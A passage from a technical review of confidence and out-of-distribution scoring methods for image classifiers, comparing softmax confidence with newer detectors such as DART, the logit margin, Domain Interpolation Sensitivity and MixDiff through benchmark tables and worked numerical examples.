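ImageNet-OOD combines new classes with errors on familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues had already tested the two separately, in a benchmark of methods from several research fields that had rarely compared their results. They measured failure detection with the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). This metric ranks the images by score, accepts only the top one, then the top two and so on, and averages the error rate over these steps. If the third of four images is the only error, the error rates are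 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.146. If the error comes last, the average is 0.063. Lower is better, and an accurate classifier has an advantage whichever score is used, so Jaeger and colleagues kept the classifier fixed where they could.

The table gives some of their results for a vision transformer, with AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
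| Wild animals, new camera sites | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| ImageNet groups with unseen subclasses | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| Tissue from another hospital | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 groups with unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |

MSP does best on every covariate shift except tissue, where the maximum logit narrowly beats it. In the last row, where the shifted images belong to new classes, the order reverses. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures.

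Those baselines include a version of MSP that repeats the prediction 50 times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and averages the probabilities. This lowered the AURC on animals at new sites from 69.5 to 65.9 with a small convolutional network, but raised it from 70.6 to 145 with the vision transformer. It therefore does not reliably improve on MSP.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons may have been unfair to MSP. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which near 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. When one logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, the confidence rounds to exactly 1, so all such images tie. This affected 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images with the vision transformer. Switching to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949 without changing any predicted labels. When a newer score beats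 a 32-bit MSP on a very confident network, the difference may therefore be due to rounding.

Tests on medical images had a similar result, though most involved no deliberate shift. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, retina photographs and microscope images of kidney cells. The methods included groups of three networks, a second network that learns to predict the first one's errors, and TrustScore, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class. None of them beat MSP consistently, and the same was true when several of the methods were tested on two other kinds of network. Groups of networks were more accurate, but no better at ranking their mistakes below their correct predictions. TrustScore did badly on kidney cells and X-rays, where the classes overlapped in feature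 space. One dataset, of colon tissue, took its training and test images from different clinical centres, so it probably contains some covariate shift.

Here too, confidence is hard to beat but works only moderately well. The scores reached an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a threshold that sends a fifth of correct predictions to a doctor, they still missed many errors on most datasets.

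### Photographs under changing light and camera settings

Paintings and digital blur are convenient for testing but differ from photographs taken with a badly set camera. To capture physical changes instead, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES, a dataset of 202,000 photographs, in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with the lamps on or off and with different sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. EfficientNet-B0, a small network, was 88.1% accurate on the originals and 58.1% on average over the manual camera settings in the test set.

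Baek and colleagues first asked whether a detector should accept or reject all these photographs, and found that neither made sense, because the scores ranged all the way from familiar to strange. They turned to a definition that Averly and Chao proposed in 2023, under which a detector should accept the images the classifier gets right and reject those it gets wrong. This amounts to failure detection with every image of a new class counted as an error. According to Yang and colleagues, Averly and Chao also found that recent OOD detectors bring no improvement on this task.

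Under this definition, MSP separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than ViM did. Baek and colleagues also compared average score with accuracy for each of the 54 combinations of light and camera settings. For MSP and ODIN, the score rose roughly in step with accuracy. For ViM, the average score rose sharply as accuracy approached zero, so ViM tended to accept the photographs on which the classifier did worst. On five sets of new classes, though, ViM was the best of the five detectors they tried.

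How strange a photograph looks to a person is also a poor guide to whether the classifier will get it wrong. Some of the camera settings that gave the highest accuracy produced pictures so bright that people would struggle to make out the subject. An ideal failure detector should accept those pictures, even though an ideal covariate shift detector should flag them. ImageNet-ES is limited because photographs of a glowing screen differ from photographs of solid objects in a room.

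### The case for detecting new classes

New-class detectors are still useful because finding new classes is a legitimate aim. Yang and colleagues give the examples of collecting data and of systems that keep learning new categories. Someone who catalogues wildlife wants to know when an unlisted species turns up, and a list of the classifier's doubtful labels for listed species would get in the way. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues defines the detector's task as finding images to which a model cannot or should not generalize, which covers both finding new classes and catching wrong predictions.

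Jaeger and colleagues do not dispute this. They ask that a method be tested on its stated purpose. By that standard, a method designed to detect new classes should not be penalised for accepting an image from a known class, such as a dog, that the classifier mislabels.

MSP is also no longer the best score on that task. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a test set drawn from ImageNet's own validation images, compares 21 post-hoc detectors. A version of Mahalanobis distance was the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. But the lowest FPR95 of any combination of detector and network was 64.4%, so even the best detector missed nearly two thirds of the out-of-distribution images. Li and colleagues think some of these errors are unavoidable with an ordinary classifier, because it has learned to tell its classes apart but hasn't learned to recognize when none of them applies.

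### Detecting new classes while tolerating a new style

Some recent detectors aim to ignore covariate shift. DART, from Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, assumes that when the weather or the camera changes, it changes for familiar and new classes alike. The two groups then move through feature space together, and a detector can follow them without the training images. It works on batches of unlabelled images:

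1. In the first batch, DART splits the images into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group by MSP.
2. It averages the features of each group, which gives one reference point for familiar classes and one for new classes.
3. It scores each image in later batches by $d_{\text{new}} / (d_{\text{known}} + d_{\text{new}})$, where the two distances run to the two reference points. An image at distance 2 from the familiar point and 6 from the new one gets 0.75.
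4. It splits the batch again by this score, discards outliers, and moves both reference points towards the averages of the new groups.

DART does this in several layers and averages the scores, because blur disturbs the early layers most, while other corruptions mainly disturb the later ones. It also uses MSP again to check periodically whether the two reference points have swapped places.

Lee and colleagues applied 15 kinds of severe corruption to both ImageNet photos and images of new classes. The average AUROC for telling them apart was 0.891 for DART, 0.800 for ODIN, 0.762 for energy, 0.728 for MSP and 0.303 for ViM. Without corruption, ViM had scored 0.876 and MSP 0.869. They attribute the drop in ViM and similar methods to stored summaries of the training data, which no longer fit the shifted images. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, OODD, which also adapts during use, had a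 higher AUROC than DART (0.836 to 0.777).

DART's performance depends on which images arrive together. In the main tests, half of each batch came from new classes. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five sets of new-class images, the AUROC fell to 0.681. They report that tracking still works when only 1% of images are from new classes, provided that the reference points start in good positions. DART cannot assess a single image that arrives first. It is also designed to accept a sketch of a horse whether or not the classifier labels it a horse, so it does not solve covariate shift detection or failure detection.

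### Recent challenges to the ranking

The best evidence against MSP comes from an almost equally simple score, the margin between the two largest logits, which Liang and colleagues used in a 2024 study. The margin ranks images exactly as MSP does when there are two classes, but the rankings can differ when there are many, because MSP also depends on the other logits.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes. Image C has a top logit of 5, a runner-up of 1 and 998 logits of 0. The exponentials of those 998 logits add up to 998, so the confidence (MSP) is only 0.13, although the top logit leads by 4. Image D has a top logit of 5, a runner-up of 4 and 998 logits of −5. Its confidence is 0.71, although the top logit leads by only 1. MSP therefore ranks D as more reliable than C, while the logit margin reverses that order.

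Liang and colleagues tested both on EVA, a classifier with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The test images were ordinary ImageNet photos, corrupted versions of them, and some photos of new classes. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, for all images and for the 10% that each score ranks highest.

| Score | All images | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 54.3 | 3.4 |
| MSP | 65.6 | 52.1 |
| kNN | 71.6 | 12.4 |
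| ViM | 107 | 53.5 |
| Energy | 118 | 141 |

The margin's lead is large among the 10% of predictions each score ranks highest, where MSP accepts errors at an average rate of about 5% and the margin at about 0.3%. kNN also beats MSP there. This matters to anyone who wants a few very reliable answers, as a hospital might. Rounding in the softmax, which the margin skips, could explain part of the gap. On the animal photos from new camera sites, the two scores were nearly tied overall, at 100 and 101, and MSP was better in the top 10%, at 13.8 against 18.4 for the margin. MSP was also slightly ahead overall on Amazon reviews. The margin is worth trying, especially with a strong many-class network, but it has not replaced MSP in general. Its results also support the older result in one respect, since the margin comes from the same logits as MSP and the detectors built for new classes still did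 worse over the full range.

Work from late 2026 mostly agrees that no newer score reliably beats confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at failure detection. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a small study that adds feature distance to confidence on unshifted images, notes that results depend on both the classifier and the signal.

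Confidence can be hard to beat and still fail when the shift is large. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and aerial images under increasingly severe corruption. Declining to answer on the least confident 10% of images should raise accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to zero as the corruption grew, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative, meaning their predictions were correct more often on the discarded images than on the rest.

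*OpenMIBOOD* describes a similar case in surgical images. A classifier gave the label "Grasper" with an average confidence of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from another dataset, because the features of unfamiliar instruments were close to that class. If an instrument is not a grasper, the label is wrong but has higher confidence than a typical correct one. Any MSP threshold high enough to catch such errors would also reject most of the correct answers.

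## How can mixing a test image with training images serve as a signal?

Every score described so far depends on the network's response to the test image alone or, in ODIN's case, to a copy with slightly altered pixels. Domain Interpolation Sensitivity (DIS), which Gokhale and colleagues proposed alongside their benchmark, instead blends training images into the test image and measures how the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes as the blend gets stronger. The idea comes from mixup, which trains classifiers on blended images.

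### Mixup, a way to train on blended images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training a classifier on pairs of images instead of single ones. The training program draws two random images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with their labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and combines both the images and the labels with the same weight $\lambda$:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j.$$

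Each label is a list of probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, mixing a photo of a horse with a photo of a guitar gives an image in which each pixel is 70% horse photo and 30% guitar photo, with a label of 0.7 for "horse" and 0.3 for "guitar". The weight $\lambda$ is drawn at random from a distribution that can favour values near 0 and 1, so that one image dominates, or spread evenly between them.

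Mixup adds almost no computation and usually improves accuracy. On ImageNet, it reduced the error rate of a ResNet-50 trained for 200 passes through the data from 23.6% to 22.1%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced a small network's error rate from 25.6% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues argue that mixup encourages a network to behave linearly between training examples, so that its output changes in proportion as one image fades into another. They checked this by blending random pairs of CIFAR-10 images and counting how often the predicted class matched neither image. This happened less often with the mixup-trained network than with an ordinary one.

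Training with mixup can also improve MSP itself, which still takes a single pass per image at test time, but the classifier has to be retrained. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) trained a network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested it on ImageNet photos of other classes. Mixup raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.806 to 0.833 on these photos, and from 0.733 to 0.959 on random noise. Neither test involved familiar classes in a new style.

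Gokhale and colleagues reasoned that if blending images during training helps a network generalize, then blending a test image with training images might show how the network will behave on an unseen domain. The analogy is loose, because in mixup the network learns from the blended label, which seems to matter a great deal. When Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but kept only the dominant image's label, mixup no longer improved how well confidence matched accuracy. At test time there is no label to blend and the network learns nothing, so the case for DIS has to rest on how well it works.

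### The score, step by step

For a test image $x$, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Classify $x$ and note the predicted class $c$.
2. Draw 16 images $x_1, \dots, x_{16}$ at random from the training set.
3. Blend each of them into the test image, pixel by pixel, as $m x_i + (1 - m) x$. The mixing coefficient $m$ is the weight of the training image and takes the values 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20.
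4. Classify all the blends. For each value of $m$, average the 16 lists of softmax probabilities.
5. Read off the average probability of class $c$ at each value of $m$. These five numbers form the curve

$$C(m) = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} p_c\big(m x_i + (1 - m) x\big).$$

6. The score $S_{\text{DIS}}(x)$ is the area under this curve from $m = 0$ to $m = 0.20$.

The class $c$ stays fixed even if the network's top prediction changes for the blends. The test image makes up at least 80% of every blend, so a person would still recognize it easily.

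Suppose, using invented values, that the classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on both image E and image F, so MSP can't tell them apart. The table shows how confidence in the original class changes as the training images are mixed in.

| Mixing coefficient | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image E | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.1725 |
| Image F | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.1480 |

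The areas come from the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so the two end points count half. For image E this gives 0.05 × (0.45 + 0.89 + 0.87 + 0.84 + 0.40) = 0.1725, and for image F it gives 0.05 × (0.45 + 0.85 + 0.76 + 0.64 + 0.26) = 0.148. A classifier that stayed at a confidence of 1 would reach the maximum area, 0.20. Dividing by 0.20 gives the average confidence along the path, which is 0.86 for E and 0.74 for F, so DIS ranks F as less familiar.

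DIS can also reverse the order that MSP gives. An image whose confidence stays at 0.80 throughout blending has an area of 0.16, and DIS ranks it above image F, even though image F starts with a confidence of 0.90.

### What blending adds to confidence

At $m = 0$ every blend is just the test image, so the curve always starts at MSP. Anything new in DIS has to come from the way the curve moves afterwards. For small $m$, a first-order approximation gives

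$$p_c\big(x + m(x_i - x)\big) \approx p_c(x) + m \, \nabla p_c(x) \cdot (x_i - x).$$

The gradient $\nabla p_c(x)$ records how fast the confidence changes with each pixel. The dot means that one multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two images and adds everything up. Averaging over the 16 training images replaces $x_i$ with their average $\bar{x}$, so

$$C(m) \approx S_{\text{MSP}}(x) + m \, g(x), \qquad g(x) = \nabla p_c(x) \cdot (\bar{x} - x).$$

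The area from 0 to 0.20 is then

$$S_{\text{DIS}}(x) \approx 0.2 \, S_{\text{MSP}}(x) + 0.02 \, g(x).$$

Dividing by 0.2 doesn't change the ranking, so to first order DIS ranks images by $S_{\text{MSP}} + 0.1\,g$, where $S_{\text{MSP}}$ is the confidence and $g$ is its slope in the direction of the average sampled training image.

In the example, the slope over the first step is −0.2 for image E and −1 for image F. The formula gives areas of 0.176 and 0.160, while the true areas are 0.1725 and 0.148. The slope accounts for a little over half of what each image loses by blending, and the bend in the curve accounts for the rest.

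The formula contains only the average of the 16 training images. For photos of assorted objects, that average is mostly a brownish or greyish blur, so to first order DIS measures how confidence responds when a picture fades towards something close to plain grey. If a sketch has black lines at brightness 0 on white paper at brightness 1, blending in 20% of a mid-grey image moves the lines to 0.1 and the paper to 0.9, which cuts the contrast by a fifth. A drop in confidence might then mean only that the classifier depends on strong contrast. Differences among the individual training images first affect DIS through the curvature.

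The slope is also very small when the classifier is nearly certain. With two classes, the slope of the confidence equals $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the gap between the logits, and this factor is 0.09 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.999. The first-order version of DIS is therefore nearly identical to MSP for very confident predictions. Larger blends can still distinguish between these predictions. A logit gap of 7 gives a confidence of 0.999, which falls to 0.88 if blending reduces the gap to 2 but stays at about 0.999 if blending barely changes the gap. This is probably the best reason to blend up to 0.20 instead of just measuring the slope.

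For an idealized mixup-trained network, blending adds nothing for familiar images. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, point out that such a network, given unlimited capacity and enough data, is exactly linear between familiar images. Let $q_c$ be the average probability of class $c$ on the 16 training images, which is about 1/7 for seven equally common classes. Then the curve is a straight line and

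$$C(m) = (1 - m)\, S_{\text{MSP}} + m \, q_c, \qquad S_{\text{DIS}} = 0.18\, S_{\text{MSP}} + 0.02 \, q_c.$$

If $q_c$ is the same for every class, DIS ranks familiar images exactly as MSP does. Images E and F would both have an area of 0.165. Even a perfectly familiar photo with a confidence of 1 would fall to 0.83 at the strongest blend, so a decline alone is no sign of shift. DIS can only use departures from the straight line. The misses that Zhang and colleagues counted suggest that real networks have many such departures, especially after ordinary training. Gokhale and colleagues mention no mixup in training their classifiers, which were therefore probably not trained on blended images.

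### Should a shifted image lose confidence faster?

DIS works only if blending lowers confidence more on shifted images than on familiar ones, which does not follow from the mathematics. Adding part of a photo to a sketch moves the sketch towards the training domain, which might make the classifier more confident. The classes of the 16 sampled images also matter, since blending a training photo of a horse with a sketch of a horse could raise the probability of "horse".

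Pang and colleagues blended test images with clean ones to defend against adversarial images, where they had a clear reason to expect confidence to drop. Blending with weight $\lambda$ on the test image shrinks the attacker's added pattern $\delta$ to $\lambda\delta$ and places it on top of a different picture. Because the pattern was made for the original picture, it tends to lose its effect, and the probability of the false label drops. They proposed using the change in the predicted class's probability after blending as a detection signal. This change is the part of DIS that remains after subtracting MSP. A drawing style, however, isn't tailored to one picture, so there is no comparable reason for confidence in a sketch to collapse.

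An experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues suggests another possible mechanism. They added increasing amounts of random noise to test images, and the ordinary network's confidence first fell, then rose again far from the training data. If a shifted image lies in that outer region, mixing it with a training image could move it into the range where confidence is lower. Random noise is different from a change in drawing style, though, and nobody seems to have checked whether cartoons or sketches show the same pattern.

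### Cost

DIS needs 65 passes through the network, one for the test image and 16 × 4 = 64 for the blends, while MSP needs one. A graphics processor can run the blends together as a batch, which saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. DIS stores only sixteen colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which hold 2.4 million numbers, about a tenth of what the kNN score stores for CIFAR-10.

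The training images are drawn at random, so the same test image can get a different score each time unless the user fixes the 16 images in advance. Gokhale and colleagues don't say whether they fixed them. Based on the first-order formula, a version that needs much less computation might use only one forward pass, one backward pass for the gradient and a single stored average image. They don't test this version. If it performed as well as the full score, the 64 extra passes would be unnecessary.

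### Results against confidence

The table compares DIS with MSP on the eight new domains of the benchmark.

| New domain | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, DIS | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, DIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, art | 0.686 | 0.709 | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 0.638 | 0.653 | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| OfficeHome, product | 0.553 | 0.565 | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| **OfficeHome, average** | 0.626 | 0.642 | 91.7% | 89.7% |
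| PACS, art | 0.665 | 0.669 | 88.7% | 82.3% |
| PACS, cartoon | 0.416 | 0.428 | 97.6% | 93.4% |
| PACS, sketch | 0.752 | 0.757 | 85.1% | 81.2% |
| **PACS, average** | 0.611 | 0.618 | 90.5% | 85.6% |
| ColoredMNIST, +80 | 0.523 | 0.524 | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| ColoredMNIST, -90 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 89.5% | 88.4% |
| **ColoredMNIST, average** | 0.594 | 0.595 | 91.6% | 91.1% |

DIS has a higher AUROC than MSP on all eight domains, but most of the gains are very small. The average AUROC rises by 0.016 on OfficeHome, 0.007 on PACS and 0.001 on ColoredMNIST. Among 1,000 random pairs of a photo and a shifted image from PACS, MSP orders 611 correctly and DIS orders 618 correctly. AUROC on PACS cartoons remains below 0.5, so DIS, like MSP, still tends to score cartoons as more familiar than photos. This is expected, because DIS starts from the MSP score and changes it only slightly.

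On ColoredMNIST, MSP was already almost at the theoretical limit in the +80 domain. It was further from the limit in the -90 domain, but DIS gained only 0.0002 there.

The improvement on PACS looks better by FPR95, which falls from 90.5% with MSP to 85.6% with DIS. With thresholds that falsely flag 50 of every 1,000 photos, MSP catches 95 of every 1,000 shifted images and DIS catches 144, about 50% more. This gain stands out because the four older scores have PACS averages within 1.3 points of one another. DIS is still a poor detector, since it misses six out of seven shifted images. The gain is probably less stable than the AUROC figures, because a few photos can change FPR95 substantially.

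Gokhale and colleagues write that DIS outperforms all the baselines. That holds for the averages on each of the three datasets, by both metrics. In the individual domains, DIS has the best result in 13 of 16 comparisons. Energy has a slightly higher AUROC on PACS art paintings (0.671 against 0.669), and GradNorm has a lower FPR95 on the product pictures of OfficeHome (93.7% against 94.8%). On the +80 domain, the FPR95 of energy is 0.2 points lower than that of DIS, and those of MSP and ODIN are 0.01 points lower.

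### The same idea applied to text

The text version of the benchmark uses a classifier trained to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. To blend a test review with a training review, the program replaces tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test review one at a time with tokens from the training review, up to a quarter of the length.

| New domain | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, DIS | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, DIS |
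|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.797 | 0.921 | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| IMDB | 0.672 | 0.622 | 84.6% | 89.6% |
| Amazon | 0.613 | 0.718 | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| **Average** | 0.694 | 0.754 | 82.3% | 78.6% |

These gains are far larger than those on images, but so is the one loss, on IMDB film reviews, where DIS is worse than MSP, energy and GradNorm by both metrics. Gokhale and colleagues drew 1,000 reviews from each new source. If they also used 1,000 from Yelp, an AUROC near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.012 from the sampling of reviews, so the gain of 0.124 on Rotten Tomatoes and the loss of 0.049 on IMDB are both unlikely to be due to chance.

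Part of the difference may come from review length, since the number of swaps depends on it. Rotten Tomatoes extracts tend to be a single sentence, while IMDB reviews often run to several paragraphs. Gokhale and colleagues report no test that separates the effect of length from that of the source. The text results show that swapping in training material can provide information that MSP doesn't, but they are little evidence about images, where the blending range is fixed and the gains are tiny.

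### Missing controls

As with the older scores, there is one classifier per dataset and no error bars, so the eight image domains aren't eight independent confirmations. The gain of 0.016 on OfficeHome is the most believable, since all three domains gained at least 0.011, but those gains come from the same network and the same set of familiar photos.

Gokhale and colleagues also give no reason for choosing 16 training images, steps of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.20. If they tried several settings and kept the ones that did best on these domains, the reported gains would somewhat overstate the gains on a new domain. With margins this small, even modest selection could matter. They report no results for other settings, so readers can't tell how sensitive the score is to these choices.

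The most useful missing experiment would replace the training images with something else, such as plain grey, random noise or photos from an unrelated collection. If grey worked equally well, DIS would be measuring sensitivity to contrast, not anything about the training domain. A related test would draw the training images only from the predicted class, or only from other classes. Pang and colleagues treat these as separate methods because their effects differ. In their idealized network, a clean image keeps its full confidence when blended with images of its own class, and loses confidence in proportion to the blend when the images come from other classes. In DIS, the share of sampled images from the predicted class depends on the dataset, and is about half on ColoredMNIST but only one or two in a hundred on OfficeHome.

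Other ways of blending are also untested. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 70 training methods that combine several examples. One of the best known, CutMix, cuts a patch out of one image and pastes it onto the same place in another. Pasting a patch of photo onto a sketch leaves the rest of the sketch at full contrast, so a test with CutMix would at least rule out the contrast explanation.

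The method also lacks a theory, though Gokhale and colleagues expect theoretical insights to follow. The first-order formula above explains why DIS and MSP give such similar results, but not why a shifted image should lose confidence faster.

### Blending for catching errors

A method from the same year gives some indirect evidence on whether blending beats simpler disturbances. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Mixup Augmentation for Data and Class-Specific Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, used it for failure detection, with networks trained by mixup. They blend the test image with several training images from every class and then undo the blend in the network's output, using the known label of the training image:

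$$\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = \frac{f(\tilde{x}) - (1 - \lambda)\, y_{\text{train}}}{\lambda},$$

where $f(\tilde{x})$ is the list of probabilities for the blend. Suppose a blend is 80% test image and 20% horse photo, and the network gives 0.65 to "dog" and 0.35 to "horse". Subtracting the 0.2 that the horse photo should contribute leaves 0.15 for "horse", and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.81 for "dog" and 0.19 for "horse". This blend counts as one vote for "dog". The uncertainty of the prediction is the entropy of all the votes, which is zero if they agree and grows as they spread over more classes. DIS, by comparison, ignores the labels of its training images.

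Lee and colleagues tested blending on 193 images of skin lesions, with 210 blends per image. When they discarded the half of the predictions with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest was 100% if they measured uncertainty by blending, 96.1% if they used rotations, flips and similar changes, and 91.7% if they switched off random parts of the network. When they discarded only a quarter, blending was the worst of the three methods, at 89.7% against 92.4% for rotations and similar changes and 91.7% for switching off parts of the network. On 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, with 1,000 blends each, switching off parts of the network did better than blending when they discarded a quarter (88.4% against 84.5%) or a half (95.6% against 90.6%). Blending was ahead only among the most certain 5%, or 50 images. Lee and colleagues describe their method as consistently better, but their CIFAR-100 results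 contradict this.

They didn't compare it with MSP or test a change of domain. But their results show that using many blends doesn't guarantee a better signal than other disturbances give, and DIS uses far fewer blends.

NeurIPS (2022) lists the DIS paper as a spotlight at the INTERPOLATE workshop on interpolation methods. Gokhale's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Reliable Semantic Vision* (2023), includes an interpolation-based technique for flagging out-of-distribution samples. Apart from that, there seems to be no published replication of DIS by late 2026, and no test on ImageNet or with a vision transformer. MixDiff, a later method that also blends test images with others, is designed to detect new classes. The margins over MSP therefore still come from only three image classifiers and one text classifier, all in the original experiments.

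## Does mixing add anything that confidence lacks?

The DIS score starts from the classifier's confidence in the unblended image, so it can improve on MSP only if blending has different effects on images with equal confidence. Gokhale and colleagues measured small gains, which leave it unclear whether this happens when the domain changes. The best later evidence comes from MixDiff, a blending method for detecting new classes, and from a 2026 study of using small image changes to detect wrong predictions.

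Blending at test time is older than DIS. Pang and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as Mixup Inference, the defence against adversarial images described earlier. Researchers later found that it gives little extra protection once attackers adapt to the blending.

### MixDiff compares the test image with known images

*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) is about detecting new classes when a classifier runs on someone else's server. Users see only the classifier's outputs, so they can't compute ODIN's gradients or kNN's feature distances, but they can send in altered images.

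The main example is a photo of a train that CLIP labels "bus" with high confidence. Blending in a photo of a camel sharply changed which parts of the picture supported the label, but the same blend had much less effect on a photo of a real bus. The proposed explanation is that the network overrates a few bus-like features of the train, and that these are easier to disturb than the features of a real bus.

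MixDiff uses this idea as follows:

1. Classify the test image $x$ and note the predicted class.
2. Take $M$ labelled images of that class as reference images.
3. Blend the test image with each of $N$ auxiliary images $x_i$, using $R$ different mixing coefficients $m_r$. Classify each blend and compute a base score $S$ from the output, such as MSP.
4. Blend the reference images with the same auxiliary images in the same proportions. For each combination, average the outputs over the $M$ reference images and compute the base score of that average, $S^*_{ri}$.
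5. Average the differences between the test image's scores and the reference scores, multiply by a constant $\beta$, and add the result to the test image's original score.

With signs chosen so that higher means more familiar, the formula is

$$S_{\text{MixDiff}}(x) = S(x) + \frac{\beta}{RN} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ S\big(m_r x_i + (1 - m_r)\, x\big) - S^*_{ri} \Big].$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier labels one image "bus" and another "bicycle", both with confidence 0.90, and that blending lowers both confidences to 0.60. The same blend lowers confidence to 0.75 for known bus photos and to 0.58 for known bicycle photos. With $\beta = 2$, the "bus" image scores 0.90 + 2 × (0.60 − 0.75) = 0.60 and the "bicycle" image scores 0.90 + 2 × (0.60 − 0.58) = 0.94. MixDiff accepts the "bicycle" image because blending lowers its confidence about as much as it does for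 known bicycle photos. DIS does not make this comparison and would treat the two images alike.

MixDiff also uses much stronger blends. Lee and colleagues used 14 auxiliary images and seven mixing coefficients from 1/8 to 7/8, so the test image supplies only an eighth of each pixel's value in the strongest blend. That takes 98 extra passes through the network per test image, compared with 64 for DIS. The 15 reference images need another 1,470 passes per class, which users can run in advance if they keep the auxiliary images fixed. A version with two auxiliary images and one coefficient needs far fewer passes and still beat its base score on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues chose most of their settings on a separate dataset, Caltech101, and reused them elsewhere, which makes tuning on the test sets less of a concern.

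### What the theorem proves

Lee and colleagues explain the method with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the score of a blend from the score's slope and curvature at the unblended image. If $d = x_i - x$ is the difference between the auxiliary image and the test image, then

$$S(x + m d) \approx S(x) + m \, d \cdot \nabla S(x) + \frac{m^2}{2} \, d^\top \nabla^2 S(x) \, d.$$

The slope term is of the same kind as the one in the first-order formula for DIS. The last term has one part from the curvature of the network and one from that of the scoring rule. Lee and colleagues found that the approximation worked well for a linear classifier on synthetic two-dimensional data. A deep network with blends of up to 7/8 is a much harder case for any formula based on small changes.

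The theorem covers only a linear classifier with two classes. It applies to an unfamiliar image that gets the same label as a reference image but with higher confidence, so MSP would accept it. By the theorem, there is some auxiliary image for which, under the approximation, the blended unfamiliar image gets a less familiar score than the blended reference image.

For example, suppose the gap between the two logits is 4 for the unfamiliar image, 2 for the reference image and −8 for an auxiliary image from the other class. In a half-and-half blend with the auxiliary image, the gaps become −2 and −3, so both blends get the other label, with confidences of 0.88 and 0.95. The unfamiliar image's blend has the lower confidence because its larger original gap offset more of the auxiliary image's gap.

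A familiar image with a gap of 4 would get the same result. In a linear model, the gap for a blend is $(1 - m)$ times the test image's gap plus $m$ times the auxiliary image's gap. With two classes, an image's label and MSP determine its gap, so two images that share both respond identically to every blend. The theorem therefore shows that blending can change the order MSP gives, but it can't show that blending separates images that MSP ties, which would require a network with a nonlinear response.

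Lee and colleagues also give a version for the maximum logit, but its condition is reversed. The unfamiliar image must have the lower logit, so the maximum logit already ranks it as less familiar. They acknowledge that the auxiliary image cancels out of the calculation.

### Small gains on new classes

Lee and colleagues tested MixDiff on five collections of small photographs. In each collection, they treated some classes as known and the rest as new. For CIFAR-10, for example, six of the ten classes were known and four were new. They used CLIP as the classifier without further training, comparing each image with the phrase "This is a photo of" followed by a class name. The table gives the average AUROC.

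| Base score | Alone | With MixDiff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.014 |
| Maximum logit | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.005 |
| Energy | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.006 |
| Entropy | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.009 |
| MCM | 0.896 | 0.904 | 0.008 |

Entropy here means the entropy of the softmax probabilities, and MCM is a version of MSP with a temperature suited to models like CLIP. MixDiff improves all five scores, but entropy without MixDiff beats MSP with it, using a tiny fraction of the computation. On CIFAR-100, the only set for which Lee and colleagues report FPR95, the gains are even less convincing. MixDiff lowers FPR95 by 0.3 points for MSP and 0.4 for entropy, but raises it by 0.2 for the maximum logit and 0.5 for energy.

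They also removed parts of the method to see which ones matter. These tests used only the classifier's probabilities, with entropy as the base score.

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain entropy | 0.891 |
| Full MixDiff | 0.899 |
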